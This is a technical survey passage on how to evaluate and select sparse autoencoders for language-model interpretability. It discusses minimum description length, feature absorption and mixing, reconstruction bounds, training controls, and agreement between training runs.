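The criterion comes from the minimum description length (MDL) principle in statistics, which treats the choice of a model as a problem of data compression. A sender wants to transmit data to a receiver in as few bits as possible. If the data contain regularities, the sender can first transmit a model of them and then only the details that the model doesn't predict. This is a two-part code, and its length is

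$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{model}).$$

A more detailed model takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer details of the data to send separately. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model with the smallest total number of bits.

Ramírez and Sapiro (2010), in *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle*, applied this to dictionaries for small patches of images. In a longer paper, *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011), they set out a code with three parts:

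$$L = L(D) + L(a \mid D) + L(e \mid a, D).$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary, $a$ contains the coefficients (equivalent to latent activations) and $e$ is the reconstruction error. Because the sender also transmits the error, the receiver can rebuild the patch exactly. Sparsity and accuracy are then both measured in bits, so the method doesn't need a hand-chosen penalty to trade one off against the other, and minimizing the total also selects the dictionary's size. All three parts must be rounded to a finite precision, since an exact real number could take infinitely many bits. Ramírez and Sapiro tested the method on image denoising and classification, but did not test whether people could interpret the dictionaries.

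In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Bricken, Batson and colleagues applied the idea to neural network features. They had no good way to tell how many latents a dictionary should have, so they suggested defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", meaning the dictionary and latent activations that together take the least information to represent. To test this, they projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of various sizes from the results, and plotted squared error against total information. The curves turned back, or "bounced", at the true number of features. Dictionaries of that size had the best trade-offs and the directions closest to the true ones. The researchers wrote that bounces in real data would be significant evidence for real features, but they presented the work as preliminary.

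Ayonrinde and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing SAEs. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latent activations for every token. They assume that there are enough tokens to make the decoder's cost per token negligible, so they count only the activations. The sender doesn't transmit the error at all. Instead, the researcher sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the criterion is

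$$\min \, \mathrm{DL}(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Loss}(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon,$$

where the loss is either the squared error or the harm to the language model's predictions.

### Independent additivity

A compressed file is short but unreadable, so a short description isn't enough for interpretability. A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could probably transmit activations in fewer bits than an SAE, but what one of its latents meant might depend on the values of all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement that they call independent additivity. If $e(z)$ is the explanation of a set of latent activations $z$, then

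$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i),$$

so a person can understand each latent separately and put the explanations together afterwards. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to check how each pair interacts.

A linear decoder meets the requirement for vectors, because the reconstruction is the sum of what each latent contributes. The requirement also restricts how one counts bits. The description length has to be a sum over latents, and the cheapest code for a latent takes on average as many bits as its entropy:

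$$\mathrm{DL}(z) = \sum_i H(p_i), \qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_v p_i(v) \log_2 p_i(v),$$

where $p_i(v)$ is how often latent $i$ has the rounded value $v$. If a latent is only ever on or off, and is on for 10% of tokens, it costs 3.32 bits when it is on and 0.15 when it is off, or 0.469 on average.

Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one exception to separate codes. Latents may form a tree in which a child can be active only when its parent is, so the sender transmits the child's activation only if the parent is active. They argue that people can still understand each tree on its own.

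Independent additivity is a weak safeguard when it applies only to vectors. The raw coordinates of an activation vector also add up, and Ayonrinde and colleagues use them as an example of a code that meets the condition. But people can't interpret those coordinates, which is why SAEs exist. A dictionary with absorption also meets the condition. The vectors for "short" add up correctly, but a reader who adds up the written explanations of the active latents won't learn that the word starts with S.

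### Counting bits for GPT-2

There is a simpler estimate for when the firing rates are unknown. For each active latent, the sender transmits its position in the dictionary, which takes $\log_2 D$ bits for a dictionary of $D$ latents, and its strength, which takes $B$ bits. With L0 active latents per token, the total is at most about

$$\mathrm{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They set $B = 7$, for an eight-bit number without its sign, as latent activations are never negative. The result is $65 \times (7 + 14.61) \approx 1{,}405$ bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates of the activation directly at seven bits each takes 5,376 bits. (Coordinates can be negative, so with the sign it would be 6,144.)

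Their other comparison is with an extremely sparse dictionary that has a separate latent for every possible context. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and the training sequences have 128, so $D = 50{,}257^{128}$ and $\log_2 D \approx 1{,}999$. With one active latent, the formula gives $1{,}999 + 7 = 2{,}006$ bits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993. When a reader asked about this on the forum where they first posted the work, the reply was that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7. The formula adds the two numbers, because the sender transmits the seven-bit strength once, not once for each bit of the position. With the corrected figure, the SAE's code is still shorter, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10.

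The comparison with the raw coordinates is also less favourable to the SAE than it looks. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes lose nothing. One can estimate how much this matters with a standard result from information theory. To transmit a normally distributed number with an error of 7% of its variance, an ideal code needs

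$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.07} \approx 1.92 \text{ bits}.$$

For 768 independent numbers, that makes 1,473 bits, nearly the same as the SAE. Real activations would need fewer, since independent, normally distributed coordinates are the hardest case. The SAE's 1,405 bits is also an upper limit, because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. With the code that Ramírez and Sapiro use for positions, the total drops to about 1,117 bits. So the SAE may still compress better than a dense code of equal accuracy, but most of the apparent fourfold saving comes from its lower accuracy.

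A more serious limitation for comparing architectures is that the simple formula gives every SAE with the same width and L0 the same number of bits. The BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 2B both had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, so both come to $40 \times (7 + 16) = 920$ bits. BatchTopK reconstructed slightly better, so if the tolerance were set at its level of error, the Matryoshka SAE would need a higher L0, and so more bits, to meet it. At a fixed width, the architecture with the better sparsity-reconstruction frontier at that tolerance therefore gets the fewest bits, even if it has ten times as much absorption. The formula adds information beyond that frontier only when the candidates differ in width. The entropy-based version can distinguish SAEs with the same width and L0 because it also depends on how often each latent fires and how its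 activation strength varies.

### The selection procedure and the test on handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Set the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for the loss. If the dataset is small, measure the loss on held-out data.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and L0 values that meet the tolerance.
3. Find the precision that the activations need, by rounding them more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance.
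4. Sort each latent's rounded activations into a histogram, compute its entropy, and add up the entropies of all latents.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs, typically for more than 1,000 passes through the data, with a tolerance of 0.0150 on the mean squared error. About five bits per active latent were enough; rounding to that precision changed the error by about 0.0001.

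In narrow SAEs with a high L0, the latents looked like small fragments that many digits could share, and in the most extreme cases like the dense patterns that principal component analysis produces. The description was long because each image needed many strengths. In wide SAEs with a low L0, the latents looked almost like whole digits from the training set. Few were active at a time, but identifying them took many bits. The shortest description lay between these extremes, with latents that looked like longer pen strokes and could appear in several different digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this minimum as similar to the bounce in Anthropic's artificial data. They also noticed that description length and the number of dead latents started to rise at about the same width, but didn't test this systematically.

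Strokes seem a better vocabulary for handwriting than dots or memorised digits, and the procedure found them without labels. But the SAEs described images, not the activations of a network, so the experiment didn't test whether the latents matched what a network represents. The judgment that strokes were best came from looking at the latents. The whole-digit latents also came from SAEs whose training stopped early to prevent overfitting, which made them noisy and may have put them at a disadvantage. The experiment shows that description length can have a sensible minimum between the extremes, but it gives little evidence about dictionaries of 65,000 latents for a language model.

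### When a combination gets its own latent

Karvonen and colleagues list the composition of independent latents as one of the known problems with using sparsity as a proxy. If two features sometimes occur together, an SAE can lower its L0 by giving the combination its own latent, even when the combination has no meaning beyond its parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this an undesirable form of feature splitting and argue that minimizing description length can prevent it.

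Take two features, A and B, each of which is either present or absent and is present on 10% of tokens. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other splits them into three latents: A without B, B without A, and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. If $q$ is the share of tokens with both features, the separate latents have an L0 of 0.20 and take $2H(0.1)$ bits. The split dictionary has an L0 of $0.20 - q$ and takes

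$$2H(0.1 - q) + H(q)$$

bits. The result depends on how often the features occur together:

| Share of tokens with both | L0, separate | L0, split | Bits, separate | Bits, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 0.025 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 is lower for the split dictionary if the two features ever occur together. In the first row, description length, unlike L0, favours the separate latents. This is an improvement, because an SAE has no good reason to merge features that occur together only by chance.

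Splitting, though, starts to save bits when the features occur together on only about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of about 0.16. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give a rough rule that splitting uses more bits when the correlation is below the features' firing rate, here 0.1.) Many features in language have correlations above 0.16. At a joint rate of 8%, the split dictionary saves more than a quarter of the bits, but its latent for "A without B" does not fire on 80% of the tokens that contain A. The dictionary with the longer description would be much better for detecting A.

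This saving arises mainly because each latent must have a separate code. If the sender could transmit A first and then use a different code for B depending on whether A was present, the separate latents would take only 0.680 bits, slightly less than the split ones. But B can occur without A, so the two don't form a tree, and independent additivity, as Ayonrinde and colleagues apply it, doesn't allow this code.

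### Parents, children and the choice of code

Ayonrinde and colleagues also argue that description length handles hierarchies better than L0 does. In their example, a standard SAE tends to learn one latent for birds and another for animals that aren't birds, which is called absorption. The alternative is a dictionary that keeps a general "animal" latent, so the sender transmits "bird" only if "animal" is active. They find that this alternative always takes fewer bits.

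The parent on 10% of tokens and child on 4% from the earlier account of absorption make it possible to check this. If both features are simply on or off, the options are:

| Dictionary | Code | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Separate, $H(0.10) + H(0.04)$ | 0.14 | 0.711 |
| Absorbed | Separate, $H(0.06) + H(0.04)$ | 0.10 | 0.570 |
| Faithful | Hierarchical, $H(0.10) + 0.10\,H(0.4)$ | 0.14 | 0.566 |

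In the hierarchical code, the child's latent needs no bits on the 90% of tokens without the parent. On the other 10%, the child is active 40% of the time. The faithful dictionary then has the shortest description, as Ayonrinde and colleagues found. But the five-step procedure adds up a separate entropy for every latent, so applying it to ordinary SAEs would make the absorbed dictionary's description 0.141 bits shorter, or about 20%. Minimizing description length therefore avoids absorption only if the code is hierarchical.

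Even with the hierarchical code, the faithful dictionary takes only 0.004 fewer bits than the absorbed one, a difference of less than 1%. The margin is small because the two dictionaries contain the same information. The activations of either one determine those of the other, so the best possible joint code would use the same number of bits for both. One could reach that minimum for the absorbed dictionary by sending "bird" first and then "other animal" only if "bird" is inactive, which also takes 0.566 bits. The faithful dictionary has the shorter code only because the tree can make sending a latent conditional on its parent being active, but not on another latent being inactive. That restriction is reasonable if one believes that concepts form hierarchies, but the preference for the faithful dictionary then comes from the restriction and not from compression itself.

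Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that the hierarchical code also needs an SAE whose encoder and decoder have the same explicit hierarchy, because otherwise it won't be easy to tell which latents depend on which. Standard SAEs have no such structure, and Matryoshka SAEs don't have an explicit tree either. But Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs can keep a parent's latent active where a standard SAE absorbs it. If latents were coded separately, description length would penalize Matryoshka SAEs for this, as L0 does.

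*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the hierarchy into the architecture of a TopK SAE. The paper contrasts this with methods such as Matryoshka that change only the training objective, and argues that an explicit hierarchy makes the latents easier to interpret and saves computation. Such an SAE is a natural candidate for the hierarchical code, but the learned tree would still have to be checked separately, because a wrong tree with the correct firing rates could give the same description length.

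### Precision, tolerance and the cost of the dictionary

The choice of precision can change which SAE has the shorter description. Suppose two SAEs are equally accurate, but one has 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, and the other has a million latents and an L0 of 50. At seven bits per strength, the simple formula gives 1,405 bits for the narrow SAE and 1,347 for the wide one. At two bits, it gives 1,080 and 1,097, so the narrow SAE has the shorter description. The order reverses at about three bits. The third step of the procedure sets the precision in a principled way, but the result then depends on the tolerance.

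Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same precision for all latents. A reader of the forum post suggested varying it, because a model might use some features only as on or off and others in fine gradations. Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that entropy already accounts for this to some extent, since a latent with only two values costs at most one bit. That is true if the latent's activations take only two values. If they vary in ways the model doesn't use, the histogram still includes that variation, which makes the description longer.

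The tolerance is harder to justify than the precision. The same reader asked whether one SAE might be better at a loose tolerance and another at a strict one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this could happen when all latents have the same precision, but hadn't tested it rigorously. If it does, using the criterion means choosing a tolerance instead of an L0. That may still be progress, because a user can sometimes say how much damage to the model's predictions is acceptable, whereas nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. For most uses of a dictionary, though, there is no obvious value for either.

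Leaving the decoder out of the description length is usually harmless. In Ramírez and Sapiro's scheme, storing a dictionary learned from $n$ samples at the appropriate precision takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per number, before any savings from structure in the dictionary. For 500 million tokens, that is 14.4 bits. The decoder of the GPT-2 SAE has 19.2 million numbers, so spread over all the tokens it adds about 0.6 bits per token, compared with 1,405 for the activations. The decoder of a dictionary with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B would add about 67 bits per token, which could matter in a close comparison.

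But omitting the decoder's bits changes the result for a dictionary that memorises its data. If such a dictionary had one latent for each of the 500 million tokens, it would take 29 bits to identify the active latent and at most seven more to give its strength. At 36 bits per token, it would easily beat the SAE, but the receiver would also need a 768-dimensional vector for every token, each taking more than 5,000 bits. The comparison with one latent per possible context avoids favouring memorisation only because it makes the dictionary astronomically large and treats all token sequences as equally likely. Real text is far more predictable. At a prediction loss of 3.0 nats, or about 4.3 bits per token, 128 tokens would take only about 554 bits, and the activation can be computed exactly from the text. So a researcher has to count the decoder's bits or check that the dictionary stays within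 the tolerance on new data, a test that memorised activations would probably fail. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend held-out data for small datasets, and they note that their criterion can't always exclude such solutions.

The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Every width needs its own search for an L0 that meets the tolerance, so five widths with six L0 values each would take 30 training runs for one architecture on one layer. Adding the entropy to the training loss might make it possible to find the balance in a single run. With separate codes for each latent, however, this would add to the pressure on the SAE to absorb parents and merge correlated features. Optimising description length directly could also weaken whatever link it has to feature quality.

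### Later assessments

Nobody appears to have shown that SAEs with shorter descriptions are more interpretable or more useful in language models. Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 example reports only bit counts, with no ratings, probing or steering. To test the link, a researcher would have to train SAEs of different widths to the same loss, then check whether those with shorter descriptions also did better on a measure that isn't based on compression.

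*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, is more positive. It claims that replacing sparsity with description length avoids undesired feature splitting, allows a principled choice of width, and makes the explanation unique. The first claim is true of independent features but not of strongly correlated ones. The second has some support from MNIST. The third is too strong, as the parent and child example shows. Suppose the parent latent points along "animal" plus "bird", and its child is a "not a bird" latent that subtracts the "bird" direction. This dictionary also reconstructs everything exactly, and the child is active on 60% of the parent's tokens instead of 40%. Since $H(0.6) = H(0.4)$, the description still takes 0.566 bits.

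*Evaluating Explanations* also objects that SAEs may not be hard to vary, as a good explanation should be. The parts of a good explanation can't be adjusted freely to fit whatever turns up, but a researcher can always add latents to the dictionary or let more of them be active. Description length discourages this to some extent, but the paper leaves open how to ensure that latents correspond to features the model uses in its later computation. No way of counting the bits in the activations can settle this, because the count would be the same if the later layers didn't use half of the latents.

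More recent theory casts doubt on the general idea that efficient codes have clean latents. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study three quantities together: the L0, which they call the rate, the squared error, and a measure of how much the latents mix true features,

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, f_\ell)\Big),$$

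where $d_i$ is the dictionary vector of latent $i$, $m$ is the number of latents and $f_\ell$ is a true feature. The separate dictionary for A and B has $P = 0$. The split one has $P = 1/6$ if the features are perpendicular, because its third latent lies halfway between them.

They prove that a stricter limit on $P$ can never lower the best L0 at a given error, or the best error at a given L0. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes options, and the cost can be zero. Their other result explains when it isn't. For perpendicular features of equal length, and under some further simplifying assumptions, every SAE with unmixed latents satisfies

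$$\text{error} + L_0 = \text{average number of active features}.$$

For A and B the right-hand side is 0.20, so an unmixed dictionary that reconstructs exactly needs an L0 of 0.20. The split dictionary needs 0.19 if the features are independent and 0.12 if they occur together on 8% of tokens. The more often features occur together, the more an SAE gains by mixing them. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that mixing is as much a response to the training data as a fault of the architecture.

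These results measure rate by L0 rather than in bits, so they don't apply directly to description length. In the example, description length is a better criterion than L0 when the features are independent, because the unmixed dictionary then takes 0.016 fewer bits. When the features occur together on 8% of tokens, the unmixed dictionary takes 0.253 more bits, so description length favours mixing, as L0 does.

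Mencattini and colleagues also used their theory to check existing interpretability metrics on public SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. A valid measure of mixing should show the same trade-off with L0 and error as $P$ does. None of the widely used metrics clearly passed, and automated interpretability did worse than much simpler measures. A valid metric could still fail this check, though, because the theory describes the best possible SAE at each L0 and error, and trained SAEs may be far from that.

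## Which measurements should guide development

Description length can favour absorbed and mixed dictionaries, so it isn't sufficient by itself, and no other single metric is either. Developers have to choose a combination of measurements, considering the resources each one takes and the faults it misses.

| Measurement | Main cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a fixed L0 | Almost nothing beyond training | Failed training, lost information | Absorption and mixing |
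| Several benchmark metrics over a range of L0 | Many SAEs, with one to two hours of evaluation each | Gains that come only from a different L0 | Faults outside the labelled concepts |
| Partly frozen controls | One more training run per control | High scores that need little learning | Faults that training itself causes |
| Similarity between dictionary vectors | SAEs at several L0 values | A badly chosen L0 | A dictionary that has learned nothing |
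| Agreement between training runs | At least one more training run | Arbitrary latents | Faults that every run shares |
| Separate scores for the most active latents | Calls to a language model | Obscure or duplicate latents that an average hides | Missing concepts |
| Inputs that differ in one labelled concept | Making and checking the pairs | Latents that merely correlate with a concept | Concepts that nobody labelled |
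| The final task, with non-SAE baselines | Labels and time for each task | SAEs that don't help | The reason an SAE fails |

### The case for keeping reconstruction

Reconstruction error takes little compute to measure and needs no labels. It also separated the SAEs in Chanin's training test more clearly than any benchmark metric did. Every use of an SAE depends on what reconstruction error measures, because nobody can interpret or edit information that the SAE has left out.

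This last argument is right in principle, but explained variance has to be extremely high before it guarantees that any particular concept has survived. Suppose that variation along a concept's direction makes up a share $s$ of the total variance. The error along that direction can't exceed the total error, so the fraction of the concept's variance that the SAE loses is at most

$$\frac{1 - \text{explained variance}}{s}.$$

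Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, so an average direction carries about 0.043% of the variance. An SAE must explain more than 99.96% of the variance to guarantee that it captures any of such a direction. SAEs for this model typically explain 70% to 85%, so they could omit a given concept completely.

The effect on the model's predictions is more informative, since it ignores variance that the model doesn't use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use it to bound the loss of the original model $M$:

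$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta.$$

Here $R$ is the expected prediction loss on new text, and $h_G$ is the model with its activation replaced by an SAE reconstruction that uses only latents that appeared in a calibration sample. The gap $\epsilon$ is the average change in loss when the full reconstruction replaces the activation. The last term covers inputs whose full reconstruction uses a latent outside the calibration sample, where $\eta$ is how often this happens and $\Delta$ is the most it can change the loss. Researchers can estimate everything on the right from held-out text, and a low total means the SAE has kept much of the information the model uses for its predictions.

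Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained informative bounds for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but their standard for "informative" is low. The bound only has to be better than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. That loss is 15.6 bits per token for GPT-2's vocabulary, compared with about 4.3 bits for a model with a loss of 3.0 nats. An SAE could therefore make the model's predictions much worse and still meet the standard. They also say that the interpretability of individual latents is outside the scope of their method.

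Reconstruction metrics are therefore more useful for rejecting SAEs that have clearly failed to train, or that badly damage the model's predictions, than for choosing among the rest.

### Matched comparisons and controls

Karvonen and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a new method train SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, with directly comparable baselines. Many of SAEBench's metrics depend strongly on L0. If a new SAE has an L0 of 80 and the baseline has 50, a higher RAVEL score may reflect only the extra active latents.

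The metrics are reported separately because any weights in a combined score would be arbitrary. Rescaling every metric to the same spread wouldn't solve this, since a noisy metric would then count as much as a precise one.

A combined score can also hide a trade-off between metrics. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random selection of a small set of training activations with selection for diversity, which picks activations far from those already chosen. Random selection was better for loss recovered and RAVEL. Selection for diversity gave better automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but it also favoured unusually large activations.

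Comparisons of this kind are feasible but take substantial compute. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. At that rate, training two architectures at six L0 values would take about 144 hours, plus 12 to 24 hours for evaluation. Training each setting three times to measure the noise would triple both figures.

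Korznikov and colleagues also offer their partly frozen SAEs as a standard control for new architectures, with a minimal protocol for using them. Running all three controls would add 36 hours at one L0 and 216 hours at six. One L0 is probably enough, because the controls test what a score means, and that is unlikely to change much between an L0 of 80 and 100.

The control should also suit the metric. The frozen encoder is the right control for probing and automated interpretability. RAVEL and steering use the dictionary vectors, so the right control for them is the fully frozen decoder.

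Reporting the margin over the control would be more informative than reporting the raw score. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE scored 0.721 on one-latent probing, 0.083 above its frozen-encoder control. If a new architecture scored 0.735 but its control scored 0.690, its margin would be only 0.045. That would suggest that more of its score comes from the selection rule or the number of latents than from what the encoder learned. Someone who only wanted a classifier might still prefer the new architecture, but its higher score would be weak evidence that it had found better features.

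### Choosing L0 from the dictionary vectors

A range of L0 values still leaves the question of which SAE to use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a statistic that needs only the dictionary, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of its vectors:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. Mixing makes the vectors more similar, so the average should be higher when L0 is wrong.

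To use the statistic, a researcher trains SAEs at several L0 values, computes $c_{\text{dec}}$ for each, and looks for the minimum. In the artificial data with 50 features, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11 across five training runs. On Gemma 2 2B, the statistic indicated an L0 that coincided with the peak in sparse probing performance. Training the SAEs takes most of the compute. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, but computing their similarities is a routine matrix multiplication.

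However, a low value doesn't show that a dictionary is good. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so a decoder frozen at uniformly random directions would score very well. The statistic makes sense only for comparing properly trained SAEs with the same architecture and width.

It also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular, as they were in this artificial data. A language model might represent French and Spanish with similar directions because the languages have a lot in common. The correct dictionary would then have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that exaggerated the difference between them. This matters less if only a small share of feature pairs are related. Checking the chosen L0 with sparse probing would still be sensible, particularly as the two have been shown to agree on only a few language models and layers.

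### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs often learn different latents even when their training runs differ only in the random starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents on one sublayer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared between runs. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

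*Position* argues that researchers should routinely measure this agreement and try to increase it. Consistent latents would let people reuse each other's interpretations instead of starting again with every dictionary. The paper proposes scoring agreement with the MCC, the average cosine similarity of paired vectors, computed between two learned dictionaries rather than between a learned dictionary and the true features.

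In a small test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs had an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, and standard SAEs had 0.63. Agreement between runs was close to these values by the end of training, so it was a good guide to how well the SAEs recovered the true features. On language-model activations, agreement between runs was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Pairs of dictionaries with high agreement also tended to have latents with similar written explanations.

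The two papers seem to disagree about which architecture is more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. In the small test, however, each sample had exactly three active features and the TopK SAE was set to use three latents, which is an unusually good match. The papers also measure agreement differently. If half the latents had matches with a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the other half had matches at 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Until someone compares the architectures under equal conditions, it is safer to measure agreement for one's own SAEs than to assume that TopK guarantees it.

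High agreement between runs can't rule out systematic faults, because two runs may share the same faults. The training loss rewards absorption in every run, and an L0 that is too low pushes every run towards mixing the same correlated features. The small test in *Position* used features that activated independently, so it couldn't reveal either problem.

Low agreement between runs isn't always a fault. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. However, different runs often covered the same low-dimensional space with different vectors, so the unstable latents weren't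 just noise.

For example, one run might cover a plane with two perpendicular latents, and another with the same pair rotated by 45°. Each latent's best match then has a cosine of only 0.71, although both runs have captured the whole plane. If a model represents some property as a plane, neither pair is more correct. A stability score for each latent is therefore more useful than one score for the whole dictionary, because it distinguishes latents whose interpretation is likely to carry over to another run from those that are risky to make claims about individually.

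Ghosh and colleagues examined how agreement depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They matched the encoder directions and the decoder directions separately. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both matchings picked the same latent in the larger run, and it counted as shared if both cosines were also above 0.7. These are the results on Gemma 2 2B:

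| Training tokens | ReLU, consistent counterpart | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, consistent counterpart | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

At 25 million training tokens, loss recovered was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, and at 5 million it was only modestly lower. A researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore stop while many latents were still changing. Ghosh and colleagues advise checking reproducibility explicitly whenever studying individual latents.

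These figures probably overstate how well latents would reproduce with new starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. The latents in one of these two pairs hardly matched in direction, and their explanations differed too, with one latent responding to the word "average" and the other to mathematical formatting. A latent can therefore have a consistent counterpart mainly because both runs started from the same weights.

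The results support developing SAEs with less compute. A team could train many variants on 50 million tokens, discard those with poor reconstruction, and train only the rest in full. But it shouldn't judge absorption from the short runs, because they could understate how much a variant would show after full training. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption grows with training, and Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs trained on less data often scored better on it than the full-sized run.

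### Latents that contribute most of the activation

An average over randomly chosen latents barely reflects the few that appear in almost every description of a text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that an SAE should provide a set of "atomic interpretable units" for explaining a model. They derive five criteria: latents should not duplicate each other, should together cover all concepts, should each have one meaning, and should not be dead, and only a few should be active on any one input. Existing metrics cover some of these criteria, but most average over latents without weighting them. Smith and colleagues raised the same problem with interpretability scores.

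To correct for this, Zhang and Wang measure each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|h_i(x)|}{\sum_j |h_j(x)|}.$$

In more than 600 SAEs, the ten most frequently firing latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. Zhang and Wang sorted each SAE's latents by average dominance and tested interpretability separately in each quarter. A language model wrote a description of a latent, and a judge used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the latent. The texts came from the low end, middle and top of the latent's activations. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

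The judge was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small and appeared in only 65% of SAEs, but it was larger for some architectures. For BatchTopK, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the most dominant quarter to 69.9% in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap. The study sampled only about 47 latents per SAE, or 12 per quarter, so anyone running this check on a single SAE should test many more.

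Zhang and Wang also looked for duplicates, which they defined as pairs of dictionary vectors with a cosine above 0.7. In the typical SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent. The statistic $c_{\text{dec}}$ would not reveal these duplicates, because in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a thousand extra pairs with a cosine of 0.9 would raise it by less than 0.000002, against a background of about 0.017. Counting the pairs above a threshold reveals them and uses the same similarity matrix.

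Some of these pairs may be examples of what they call feature sharding, in which several latents write almost the same direction but fire in different contexts. An SAE might have one latent for colour in descriptions of clothing and another for colour in descriptions of food, but none for colour in general. This would not affect reconstruction or L0, because only one of the two latents would fire at a time.

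Their example from a real SAE is less convincing. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and they fired together on only 7 of the 366 tokens where either did. Adding either vector to the model raised the score of the same chosen word by a similar amount. But the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.74, so we should expect them to have similar effects, and a person might well want separate latents for articles and possessives. A high count of similar pairs is a reason to inspect them, and some will turn out to reflect legitimate distinctions.

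They also report that sparser SAEs have more dominant latents, and take this as a sign that sparsity may concentrate activation in fewer latents without separating concepts. Part of this increase is arithmetic, since the average active latent accounts for 5% of the activation when 20 are active and 0.5% when 200 are. The recommendation to check the dominant latents separately doesn't depend on their interpretation, and is useful mainly for people who read explanations of whole texts or trace how a model reached an answer, where the same few latents keep appearing.

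### Labelled concepts with controlled changes

Sparse probing checks whether a latent's activations correlate with a labelled concept, but a latent may correlate with a concept it doesn't detect. If most birds with spotted breasts in a dataset are thrushes, a latent for thrushes will seem to detect spots. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of images that differ in one concept. For synCUB, an image-editing model changed one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern, but kept the bird's pose and the background. For synCOCO, it removed one type of object from a scene. A classifier checked the edits first, and then people did.

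The test has two stages:

1. On ordinary labelled images, find up to three latents that together match the concept. The method picks the latent that agrees best with the labels, sets aside the images it covers, and looks for another latent to cover the rest. It stops if the next latent doesn't help.
2. On the edited pairs, check whether these latents switch on when the concept appears and off when it disappears.

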